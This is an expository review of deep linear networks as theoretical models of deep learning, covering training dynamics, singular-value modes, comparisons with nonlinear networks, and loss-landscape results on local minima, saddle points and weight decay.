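# Deep linear networks as models of deep learning: what they show about depth, width and connectivity, and what carries over to trained networks

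## What is left of a deep network without activations and normalisation

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions and, usually, without normalisation layers. It multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, so it can compute only linear functions. Researchers study these networks because their weights still follow nonlinear equations during training. These equations depend on the number of layers and, under some assumptions, have exact solutions. Researchers hope the solutions explain something about the depth, width and connectivity of ordinary networks, whose training equations are mostly too hard to solve.

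### Layers, activations, normalisation

An ordinary feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs. The weights make up a matrix W with one row per unit, so for an input vector x the sums are the entries of Wx. The layer then applies an activation function to each sum separately. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two older functions, sigmoid and tanh, map any number into the intervals from 0 to 1 and from -1 to 1 respectively. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's error on a set of examples.

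Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the sums before the activation function acts on them. BatchNorm, as *Layer Normalization* (2016) describes it, rescales each sum according to its variance over the current batch of training examples. LayerNorm instead uses the mean and variance over the units of one layer, separately for each example. It turns both the sums (1, 3) and the sums (2, 6) into (-1, 1). Doubling the input to a linear operation doubles its output, so LayerNorm is nonlinear. BatchNorm is also nonlinear during training, because its statistics depend on the batch. Theorists who want a linear network therefore usually leave out normalisation as well as activations.

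A deep network without activations and normalisation still has depth, width and connectivity. Depth, written L, is the number of weight matrices between input and output. Width is the number of units in a layer. Connectivity is the pattern of which units feed which. In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, while a convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the input. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and a recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step.

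### The product collapses to one matrix

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, define the deep linear network as

f(x) = W_L W_(L-1) ... W_1 x, with L at least 2.

Matrix multiplication is associative, so W_2(W_1 x) equals (W_2 W_1)x, and applying this step L - 1 times reduces L layers to a single matrix W = W_L ... W_1. One linear layer can therefore compute any function that a hundred can. Layers with constant offsets (biases), of the form Wx + b, also collapse to one layer of that form.

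A linear network can compute far less than one with activations. Every linear function satisfies f(-x) = -f(x), so no linear network can compute the absolute value of a number, which two ReLU units compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). Much of the later work builds on *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), in which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli accept that linear networks will underfit complex real-world problems. They offer these networks as a starting point for understanding how learning unfolds, which is a separate question from what a network can represent.

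Extra linear layers can even reduce the set of functions a network can represent. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* includes an exercise on finding an example. Suppose ten inputs pass through a single hidden unit to ten outputs. Every output is then a multiple of that unit's value, so the network cannot represent most 10-by-10 matrices. The narrow layer limits the rank of W, the number of independent directions in its output. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) rules this out by assuming that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Under that assumption, a deep linear network can represent every linear function and no others.

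All of this holds for real numbers, but computers round, and rounding is not linear. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number is m = 2^-126, about 10^-38. If software rounds anything smaller in magnitude to zero, the result of addition depends on its order. Adding 2.5m and -1.6m gives 0.9m, which becomes 0, and adding m then gives m. Adding -1.6m and m first gives -0.6m, which also becomes 0, and adding 2.5m then gives 2.5m. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) used this effect on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A network of three linear layers trained by backpropagation reached 92% accuracy on test images. Jakob Foerster, who wrote the post, then scaled the network's activations down to the range where this rounding occurs. Backpropagation does not account for the rounding, so he trained this version with evolution strategies,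 a method that estimates gradients by trying random changes to the weights. Test accuracy rose to 96.7%.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) later went much further in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proving that floating-point networks with no activation function but the identity can represent the rounded version of any function on inputs between -1 and 1. The result depends on carefully constructed weights, and it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find them. With activations of ordinary size, the rounding errors in a "linear" network are also tiny. For networks trained in the usual way, the exact arithmetic assumed in the theory of deep linear networks is therefore a safe approximation.

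### Why two weights do not learn like one

The smallest deep linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = abx.

Suppose the correct answer is sx for some number s, and that x² has mean 1. The mean squared error, halved to simplify the derivatives, is then ½(s - ab)². Linear regression would fit a single weight θ with the loss ½(s - θ)². Since ab can equal any θ, both models represent the same functions.

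However, only the regression loss, a parabola in θ, is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never dips below it. For the loss in a and b with s = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (-1, -1) both give zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a loss of ½, which is above the line joining the two solutions. Cohen and Razin give a more general argument. When all the weight matrices are zero, the gradient is also zero, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrices as factors. A convex function has its global minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so the loss of a deep linear network is not convex unless the best answer is to output zero for every input.

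Non-convexity alone says little about how training proceeds. For that, one needs the equations of motion. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit in which the steps become infinitely small, so that the weights trace smooth curves and calculus applies. Cohen and Razin note that many results for gradient flow carry over to gradient descent with finite steps. For the two-weight network, gradient flow gives

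da/dt = b(s - ab), db/dt = a(s - ab),

where regression gives simply dθ/dt = s - θ. In regression, the speed of learning depends only on the remaining error. In the two-weight network, each weight's speed is also multiplied by the size of the other weight. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual scaling the dynamical feedback principle, and they regard it as the main thing that layered structure contributes to learning.

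The output depends on the two weights only through their product ab, which changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s - ab). With s = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the product is 0.0001 and grows at a rate of about 0.0002. A regression weight of the same size grows at a rate of almost 1, about 5,000 times faster. The rates are equal when both the product and the regression weight are 0.5, and at higher values the two-weight network is faster. The product therefore grows slowly for a long time and then rises quickly, whereas regression moves fastest at the start and then slows down. An extra weight can also matter when the loss is not squared error. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) reports that adding a single scalar has an immense effect on linear regression with losses that penalise large errors more steeply than the square does.

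The same two equations keep a² - b² constant during training, because multiplying the first by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides identical. If the two weights start equal in size, they stay equal. Cohen and Razin prove a matrix version for any depth, in which W_(j+1)ᵀ W_(j+1) - W_j W_jᵀ stays constant for every pair of neighbouring layers (ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped). When that difference is zero, the layers are called balanced, and neighbouring weight matrices share the same nonzero singular values. Networks that start from very small weights are nearly balanced, which is one reason so much of the theory assumes a small start.

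### Modes, singular values and whitened inputs

Real networks have many inputs and outputs, and their weights interact. The singular value decomposition separates these interactions by writing any matrix as a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values.

In one simple task with two inputs and two outputs, the correct answers are y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 and y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2. The matrix M for this task has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It triples the input (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, -1) unchanged. These two directions are perpendicular, and M acts on each without mixing in the other. Any other input is a combination of them. For example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, -1), so its output is half of (3, 3) plus half of (1, -1), or (2, 1), which matches the formulas.

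Each such pair of an input direction and the output direction it leads to is a mode of the task, and the singular value s is the mode's strength. Here the strengths are 3 and 1. The input and output directions are the same in this example because M is symmetric. In general they differ and may even have different numbers of components.

The inputs affect learning speed independently of the layers. If one input has a hundred times the variance of another, plain regression learns its weight a hundred times faster. Correlations between inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, also make the learning of one weight depend on the others. Theorists remove both effects by assuming whitened inputs, which have been rescaled and rotated so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network needs to learn is then in the matrix that relates inputs to outputs. The assumption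 is restrictive because real data are seldom whitened.

For the two-by-two task, whitening makes the loss equal, up to a constant, to half the sum of the squared entries of M - W_2 W_1. Saxe and colleagues considered networks whose starting weights already line up with the modes: the first layer reads off the input directions, the second writes to the output directions, and each mode has its own channel through the hidden layer. The loss then becomes

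½(3 - a_1 b_1)² + ½(1 - a_2 b_2)²,

which is two copies of the two-weight problem side by side. Neither copy affects the other, and each has an exact solution. Starting from random weights the modes do compete for hidden units at first, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that small random starts follow nearly the same curves as the aligned ones. The mode of strength 3 rises before the mode of strength 1, and much of what linear networks have to say about the order of learning begins from that fact.

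With a single hidden unit, the network in this example can represent only one mode. According to Saxe and colleagues, training then ends at the closest matrix the network can represent. Here that is the strength-3 mode alone, a matrix whose four entries are all 1.5.

### Two meanings of "linearised"

Deep learning theory papers use the word "linear" for two different simplifications, which Simon and colleagues compare. One removes the activations, which makes the network linear in its input. The other keeps the activations and replaces the network with its first-order expansion around its starting weights, which makes it linear in its weights.

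The small nonlinear network a tanh(bx) shows the difference. Without the tanh it becomes abx, a straight line in x whose slope is a product of weights. Expanded around starting weights a₀ and b₀, it becomes

a tanh(b₀x) + (b - b₀) a₀x (1 - tanh²(b₀x)).

This is a curve in x, but a and b now enter only as plain multipliers, never multiplied together or inside the tanh.

| Model | Linear in the input? | Linear in the weights? |
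|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, θx | yes | yes |
| Deep linear network, abx | yes | no |
| Network linearised in its parameters | no | yes |
| Nonlinear network, a tanh(bx) | no | no |

From here on, "linear network" always means a network without activations, and the other simplification keeps its longer name, "network linearised in its parameters".

That second model deserves a short account, because it is the main rival to the linear network as a solvable model of training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that under gradient descent the output of any network evolves according to a kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how far a training step on one of them moves the output for the other. The neural tangent kernel is

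K(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x'),

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. In general K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, K stays constant throughout training as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The network then learns exactly as its linearised version does, and for squared error that is a solvable problem. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, checked the claim at finite widths. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images, the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to one over the width.

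Simon and colleagues point out that a network linearised in its parameters does not learn new features, so it often overestimates how much training data real networks need. It also leaves out the non-convex optimisation that makes deep learning hard to analyse. But they cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models takes place close to this linearised regime.

The two simplifications are independent, and a deep linear network can be close to its linearised version or far from it. For f(x) = abx the kernel is (a² + b²)xx'. With s = 1 and a start at a = b = 0.01, the factor a² + b² grows from 0.0002 to 2 during training, so an expansion around the starting weights no longer approximates the network. With a start at a = 10 and b = 0, the conservation of a² - b² keeps the weights near where they began. Here a ends at about 10.0005 and b at about 0.1, and the factor moves only from 100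 to 100.02. The fitted function is the same in both cases. The first case is called rich learning and the second lazy learning.

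## Three views of what linear networks can teach

Researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour of a linear network like abx carries over to networks with nonlinear activations. Some want theorists to learn all they can from linear models before they add activations. Others think linear networks leave out what makes deep learning work, so they solve small nonlinear models instead. A third group starts from the linear solution and adds nonlinearity in controlled amounts. The groups overlap. Andrew Saxe, for example, worked out early exact solutions for linear networks and has since co-written nonlinear extensions of them.

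### Linear models first

Nam and colleagues argue that new studies should put the dynamics of layered structure ahead of activations "until its limits are fully explored". They base this on the feedback principle, which says that each weight in abx sets the learning speed of the other. The feedback is strong when a and b start small and equal, and weak when one starts far larger than the other. It is also weak when ab starts close to the target s, because training ends before the feedback can act. They use these cases to explain four behaviours of trained networks: the sudden appearance of new skills, the collapse of last-layer features onto a few directions, the split between lazy and rich learning, and grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy.

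The task with modes of strength 3 and 1 shows what feedback does. If a mode's two weights start equal, with product u₀, the product follows

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ - 1) e^(-2st)).

Suppose both modes start at u₀ = 0.0001. The strength-3 mode reaches half its final value at t = 1.7, when the strength-1 mode has reached only 0.003. Plain regression starting from zero learns each mode as s(1 - e^(-t)), so both reach half their final values at the same time. The extra layer accounts for the difference, because the two models can represent the same functions and train on the same data with the same loss.

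In *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, a summary of his thesis, Saxe values linear networks mainly because they isolate the effect of depth on training. Adding a layer to an ordinary network changes both what it can represent and how it trains, so the two effects are hard to separate. Linear networks "fully control for representational power", because they compute a linear function at any depth. Saxe considers the linear case a prerequisite for a theory of nonlinear networks.

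Nam and colleagues extend this reasoning to activations. If a phenomenon appears in a network without activations, it does not require them or any special feature of the data that the linear model lacks. They point out that researchers first attributed grokking to the complexity of algorithmic datasets, but that layered linear models now reproduce it.

*Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) gave some early support for taking linear networks this seriously. It examined the loss along straight lines through the space of weights. In abx, for example, the loss along the line between the solutions (-1, -1) and (1, 1) has a hump at (0, 0). The paper calculated such curves for linear networks and found them "strikingly similar" to those it had measured in deep nonlinear networks. But the similarity is in their shape, and many different surfaces could have a hump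 between two solutions.

Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly and use to build intuition about more complicated systems. They list several behaviours that linear networks share with ordinary ones, including abrupt transitions during training and final solutions that depend on the starting weights. Their more modest argument for studying linear networks is that any complete theory of deep learning will have to cover them as a special case.

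The comparison with physics is a good one, but physicists know how far their approximation holds, and theorists can work this out for only some activations. A pendulum behaves like a harmonic oscillator for small swings. Replacing sin θ with θ overstates the restoring force by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees. Similarly, a tanh unit is almost linear when its sums are small, since tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, but tanh(1) is only 0.76. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) makes this argument for smooth activations such as tanh and Swish, and cautions that the wider claim rests on a "philosophy" that linear networks can approximate nonlinear ones. ReLU has no such range, because its kink at zero remains however small the sums are. Even for tanh, the approximation may be guaranteed only at the start of training, because the theory usually assumes small starting weights, which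 then grow.

### What linear networks leave out

The squared error of a linear network depends on very little of the data. With one input, one output and a network whose weights multiply to w, the average squared error is

E[(y - wx)²] = E[y²] - 2w E[xy] + w² E[x²],

where E denotes the average over the data. Apart from a constant, only E[xy] and E[x²] appear. With many inputs and outputs, these become the input-output and input-input correlations, as Saxe and colleagues show in their equations of motion. Nothing else about the data can affect training at any depth or width.

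Linear networks therefore cannot learn some very simple tasks. Let x_1 and x_2 each be 1 or -1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer y be their product, a version of the XOR function that a small ReLU network can represent exactly. The averages of y times x_1 and y times x_2 are both zero, just as they are when labels are chosen by tossing a coin. Gradient flow on a linear network therefore follows the same path on XOR as on random labels, and ends with an output of zero.

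*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a similar limit on a linear network's predictions. If a test input is the sum of two training inputs, the network's output is the sum of its outputs on those two inputs, both before and after training. The book recommends deep linear networks for approximating linear functions.

A stronger criticism is that activations change how learning happens, as well as what a network can represent. Consider hidden units with weight vectors w_k that feed a single output through weights b_k. In a linear network, gradient flow gives

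dw_k/dt = b_k E[(y - f(x)) x].

The average on the right is the same vector for every unit, so at any moment all the hidden units move along one line. With ReLU, each unit averages only over the inputs that switch it on, so different units can move in different directions and learn different patterns. *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one example and different outputs for different examples. In a linear network, the gradients of all units connected to the same part of the input are parallel. With a nonlinearity, the paper finds many local optima that correspond to different patterns in the data, and units that specialise in these patterns.

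Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, make specialisation their central test. They train a student network on the answers of a teacher network of the same shape, and call feature learning strong when the student recovers the teacher's hidden weights. A linear student cannot do this, because the data never determine the hidden weights. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output abx unchanged, and in wider linear networks the second layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units. Barbier and colleagues conclude that linear networks allow "only weak notions of feature learning". They also fault another popular solvable model, the shallow network with a quadratic activation, because it can learn only a quadratic approximation of its target.

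Their alternative is a nonlinear, fully connected network with several layers, a width proportional to the number of inputs, and about as many training examples as weights. They calculate the best possible test error and which of the teacher's features a student can recover from a given amount of data. The student recovers these features in abrupt transitions, starting with the layers nearest the input. In one comparison with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the nonlinear student beat a model with fixed random features and about three times as many trainable parameters. They started that student close to the teacher's weights, so the comparison shows what is achievable, and they report that practical algorithms can get stuck at worse solutions. Their theory applies only to networks that have finished training, whereas the linear solutions describe how learning unfolds.

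Other nonlinear models do describe training, and at least one has supported a conclusion from linear networks. Linear networks with small initial weights learn strong modes first, which favours solutions of low rank. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, studied a nonlinear network whose training amounts to filling in the missing entries of a tensor, a table with more than two indices. They found a similar greedy search for solutions of low tensor rank, which they proved under certain conditions and observed in experiments under others. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes both models as limited stand-ins for deep learning, because the linear one lacks nonlinearity and the tensor one lacks depth, and analyses a model that has both.

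People who work on linear networks accept much of this criticism. Nam and colleagues concede that nobody uses linear networks in practice and that explaining some phenomena may require activations, but they reply that nobody yet knows which ones. Saxe and colleagues found that a tanh network learned one hierarchically organised task much as their linear theory predicts, but they thought the match "likely to be problem dependent". Simon and colleagues note that the exact solutions usually need simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. They also find the nonlinear alternatives unsatisfactory, because each captures only part of nonlinear learning and no common framework has emerged.

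### Adding nonlinearity to the linear solution

Since a ReLU unit is either on or off, one can write a two-layer ReLU network as

f(x) = W_2 D(x) W_1 x,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. While D stays the same, the network is linear. *Multilinear compressive sensing and an application to convolutional linear networks* (2017) notes that there are only finitely many on/off patterns, so the pattern is piecewise constant, and it takes this as a strong argument for studying linear networks with additional structure.

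In the smallest case, this argument works perfectly. Let f(x) = a ReLU(bx) with a and b positive, let the correct answer be s ReLU(x), and let x be symmetric around zero with E[x²] = 1. The unit is on for half of the data, so the loss is ¼(s - ab)² and gradient flow gives

da/dt = ½ b(s - ab), db/dt = ½ a(s - ab).

These are the linear equations at half speed. Here the unit is on for exactly the positive inputs throughout training. With more inputs, the weight vectors can rotate and change which inputs switch each unit on, so the linear equations no longer describe all of training. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, avoid this problem by using gated linear networks, which can compute nonlinear functions but whose learning dynamics can still be reduced exactly.

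Another approach is to treat the activation as a perturbation, a small correction to a solvable problem. Nam and colleagues suggest this for ReLU because ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z| is partly linear. Theorists can study z + ε|z| for small ε, but ReLU's two terms are equally large, so it is proportional to the case ε = 1.

One can also keep the linear formula and let the activation change its constants. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) does this for a single step of gradient descent. As in the linear model, the weight matrix after that step is the sum of its random starting values and a signal from the data. The activation and the extra layers change only the effective variance of the random part and the effective strength of the signal. The paper's results for later steps are numerical.

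Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the whole course of training and compare two activations. Their subject is how consistently a network represents a concept. Suppose the data are red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average hidden features of red circles from those of red squares gives a "shape" direction among red things, and the same subtraction gives one among blue things. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 when they are parallel. For a linear network whose output layer always fits as well as it can, and for data with a suitable symmetry, Yang and colleagues derive the value at the end of training:

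α = (1 - √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

For the inputs, ν_x is the strength of the mode that mixes shape with colour divided by the strength of the shape mode. ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, α is 0.67. If the targets contain no mixed mode, α is 1.

Yang and colleagues then analyse infinitely wide nonlinear networks. With erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh, the network approximately follows the linear theory. With ReLU, α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Both activations make the directions less consistent in a unit's output than in its summed input. Linear networks cannot show this effect because their units output the sum unchanged, but they found evidence for it in Gemma 4, a large language model.

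Nonlinear activations also introduce questions that don't arise in linear networks. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) tests how well intuitions from linear networks transfer to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When the teacher is nonlinear, its number of hidden units measures the complexity of the task, so one can ask whether some student size is best for a given teacher and amount of data.

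### What a linear example proves

Nam and colleagues are right that a phenomenon that appears in networks without nonlinear activations does not need them. But layered structure may not be what causes the phenomenon in networks that have them, because the same effect can have more than one sufficient cause.

The loss of the network abx has a long plateau when the weights start small. The model tanh(θx), which has one weight and no hidden layer, can also produce one. Suppose the only training example is x = 1, y = 0.5, and θ starts at -5. The error is about 1.5, but the slope of tanh at -5 is only 0.00018, so θ moves about 5,500 times more slowly than a linear regression weight with the same error. A plateau in a deep tanh network may therefore come from its layers, its saturated units, or both.

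An experimenter can tell the two plateaus apart by changing the starting weights. For abx with s = 1, larger starting weights shorten the plateau. The product is halfway at t = 4.6 if both weights start at 0.01, and at t = 2.3 if they start at 0.1. For the single tanh unit, moving the start from -5 to -10 makes learning about 22,000 times slower at first. The linear theory is more useful here for making predictions like these than as an example of a plateau.

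A linear model may also depend on nonlinear features that its designer supplies. Linear networks cannot learn XOR from x_1 and x_2, but they can if someone supplies the product x_1 x_2 as an input. Training abx_1x_2 then follows the same equations as training abx. Nam and colleagues allow such inputs in what they call layerwise linear models. Their account of suddenly appearing skills uses functions that already compute each skill, and it matches the timing of skills in a two-layer ReLU network. This match is good evidence about when a network learns a skill, but not about how the hidden units come to compute it. Their explanation is that skills that differ in frequency emerge at different times, so the network learns them almost independently. For the collapse of last-layer features, they say only that one can expect the linear result to hold approximately with activations.

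Experiments on networks with activations can give better evidence. Nam and colleagues cite work that shortened the delay in grokking by changing the relative size of a transformer's layers at the start of training. That experiment changed the layered structure itself and kept the activations.

If a phenomenon disappears when activations are removed, that helps explain it. Networks that train on one task after another sometimes lose the ability to fit new tasks. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that this does not happen to deep linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, and its experiments suggest the same for linear networks in general. Layers alone therefore do not cause the problem in the cases the paper studied, and activations are part of the explanation.

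### Form, direction and failure

When theorists apply a conclusion about linear networks to nonlinear ones, the result can hold in form, hold in direction or fail. The time at which a mode reaches half its final strength is a convenient example. In the two-layer linear network, this time is

T = ln(s/u₀ - 1) / (2s).

| Grade | What the half-way times in a nonlinear network look like |
|---|---|
| Holds in form | They follow the same formula, if necessary with another constant in place of the 2 |
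| Holds in direction | Stronger modes come first, but the times do not follow the formula |
| Fails | Stronger modes do not come first |

The same new constant has to work for all the modes, because a separate constant for each mode could fit any set of times. The form holds for the single ReLU unit above, with 1 in place of 2.

A conclusion's grade applies only under particular conditions, such as the activation, the size of the starting weights and the task. The formula for α nearly holds in form for erf. For ReLU, where the balance between inputs and targets shifts, it holds at most in direction. The linear prediction that a network will learn nothing from XOR is wrong for an ordinary ReLU network. Conclusions about what a network can represent will usually fail in this way, while conclusions about the timing of learning are more likely to hold.

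### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about which question matters most. Cohen and Razin divide the theory of deep learning into expressiveness (what networks can represent), optimisation (whether training finds a good solution) and generalisation (how well that solution does on new data). They treat linear networks as a fundamental model of the last two. Barbier and colleagues argue that expressiveness cannot be set aside, because a network that can represent little has few features to learn.

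Researchers also disagree about how much activations affect training. A corrected linear equation may be enough if units rarely switch on or off during training, but it will not be if units specialise and new local optima appear. The size of the effect depends on the network and the task, and one can measure it by recording which units are active during training.

The last disagreement is about whether to start with linear networks. Nam and colleagues would try the linear explanation first and turn to activations only where it fails. Barbier and colleagues think the limits of linear networks are already clear enough to justify working on nonlinear ones directly. Simon and colleagues call linear networks one of the field's two "workhorse" solvable models, but the first open problem they list is to find a solvable model of learning that is both deep and nonlinear.

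## Local minima and saddle points with and without activations

Gradient descent stops making progress where the gradient is zero. Such a point is a local minimum if no nearby weights give a lower loss, and a saddle point if the loss falls in some direction. A local minimum is bad if much better weights exist elsewhere, because no small step reduces the loss. Under mild conditions, the loss of a deep linear network has no bad local minima, even though it is not convex.

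### Every local minimum is global

Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that, for a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle point. As restated in Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), their result assumes that the input and output have the same size, the hidden layer is narrower than both, the data have full rank, and (for whitened inputs) no two modes have the same strength.

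The task with modes of strength 3 and 1 shows why a narrow network does not get trapped. Suppose its single hidden unit has learned the weaker mode, which gives a loss of 4.5, whereas the stronger mode would give 0.5. If the unit's input and output directions rotate together by an angle θ from the weaker mode towards the stronger one, with its weights scaled to minimise the loss at each angle, the loss is 5 - ½(1 + 2 sin²θ)². This decreases steadily from 4.5 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at θ = 90°, so the weaker-mode solution is a saddle point.

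Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the result holds at any depth. Kawaguchi proved it for squared error with hidden layers of any width, showing that every point of zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle point. The proof assumes that the output has no more dimensions than the input, along with the earlier conditions on rank and distinct strengths. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof by showing that each local minimum of the deep model corresponds to a local minimum of the single-matrix model.

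Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, need no assumptions about the data. They allow any convex, differentiable loss, including the usual classification losses, but they require every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

Their argument is easy to follow for the network abx with loss ½(1 - ab)². The derivative with respect to a is -b(1 - ab), so if b is not zero, it vanishes only at the solutions, where ab = 1. When b = 0, the output is zero for every a, so changing a does not change the loss. If some point with b = 0 were a local minimum, the nearby points with b = 0 would therefore be local minima too. The derivative with respect to b, which is -a when b = 0, would then have to be zero at all of them. This is impossible because a varies, so there is no such minimum. The matrix proof similarly changes later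 layers in directions that earlier layers have set to zero, which leaves the product of the matrices unchanged.

The loss does have to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample with two outputs, x and y, and the loss |x| + max(1 - y, 0), which leaves out a constant they subtract. Suppose the input is 1, the first-layer weight is 0 and the output weights are (1, 0). Both outputs are then 0 and the loss is 1, although a loss of 0 is possible. Changing the first weight to a small ε and the output weights to (1, δ) gives a loss of 1 + |ε| - εδ, which is never below 1 while δ is between -1 and 1, so the kink in |x| creates a local minimum that is not global.

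### Depth flattens the saddle at zero

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves around a point. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in some direction. For the loss ½(1 - ab)² at a = b = 0, the Hessian has rows (0, -1) and (-1, 0), with eigenvalues +1 and -1. Near this point, the loss falls along a = b = t, where it equals ½ - t² + ½t⁴, and rises along a = -b = t. Gradient flow converges to this saddle only if it starts with a = -b.

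For three weights, the loss is ½(1 - abc)². Every second derivative contains at least one weight as a factor, so the Hessian is zero when all the weights are zero. Along a = b = c = t, the loss is ½ - t³ + ½t⁶, which falls as t increases from zero. Zero is therefore still a saddle point, but a much flatter one than in the two-weight network. With all weights at 0.01, the gradient for each weight has size about 0.01 in the two-weight network and 0.0001 in the three-weight network, so the three-weight network has a longer plateau in its learning curve.

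Kawaguchi proved that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle point, and suggests that algorithms that exploit this could train such networks in polynomial time. Kawaguchi also proved that with two or more hidden layers, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddle points, but left open how to deal with these points efficiently.

The point where all weights are zero is only one of the saddle points. For whitened inputs and wide enough layers, every subset of modes has at least one point of zero gradient where the network has learned only those modes. In the two-mode task, the loss is 5 if the network has learned nothing, 4.5 with the weak mode alone, 0.5 with the strong mode alone and 0 with both. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a test for full-rank data: a point of zero gradient is a global minimum if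 the product of the weight matrices has full rank, and a saddle point otherwise. By this test, the points where the network has learned both modes are global minima, and those in the other three cases are saddle points.

The strong-mode and weak-mode saddles also differ in shape when there are two or more hidden layers. According to *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026), a network that has learned only the weak mode can reduce its loss by replacing it with the strong one, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A network that has learned only the strong mode is at a flat saddle, because adding the weak mode requires small changes in every layer at once.

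### A weight penalty makes zero a trap

Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. With a penalty of strength λ, the two-weight loss is

½(1 - ab)² + ½λ(a² + b²).

The eigenvalues at zero are now λ + 1 and λ - 1. Zero remains a saddle point when λ is below 1. When λ is above 1, zero is the global minimum, where the network outputs zero for every input.

With three weights, the Hessian at zero comes only from the penalty, so all its eigenvalues equal λ and zero is a local minimum for every positive λ. Halving small weights divides the possible gain from fitting the data by eight but the penalty by only four, so the penalty outweighs the gain close to zero. For λ = 0.01 and three equal weights, gradient flow shrinks the weights to zero if they start below about 0.01 and reaches the good minimum if they start above it. The loss is 0.5 at zero and 0.015 at the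 good minimum.

*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* proves this for networks of any width with a single output. It also estimates how large the trap is. For D hidden layers of width d, the radius is roughly

(λ / |E[xy]|)^(1/(D-1)) / d,

where |E[xy]| is the length of the vector of input-output correlations. In the three-weight example this gives 0.01, in agreement with the direct calculation. Common random starting weights have a size of about 1/√d, so they can fall inside the trap when the correlations are weak.

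The paper tested this on ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. When the correlations were weak enough, networks with standard starting weights stayed at the trivial solution, while linear regression always did better. In another experiment, with a strong enough penalty, ResNet18, an image classifier with skip connections, did no better than a trivial model on CIFAR-10, while linear regression still did better.

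The effect carries over to tanh and ReLU because both functions are zero at zero and grow at most in proportion to their input. When the weights are near zero, the output of a three-layer network is therefore still at most about the product of three small factors.

Ladewig and colleagues study how a linear network changes with the penalty λ. With one hidden layer and whitened inputs, the best solution learns each mode to the strength s - λ and drops it when λ reaches s. If λ falls gradually from 4 in the two-mode task, the strong mode appears at 3 and the weak one at 1, and both grow smoothly from zero. With two hidden layers, the modes appear in jumps. For a mode of strength 1, their formula gives a threshold of λ = 0.40, where the best solution jumps from 0 to 0.5. Near the threshold, a barrier separates two minima, so a trained network can stay in the worse one. In general, a weak penalty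 turns the flat saddles, where the network has learned only its strongest modes, into local minima.

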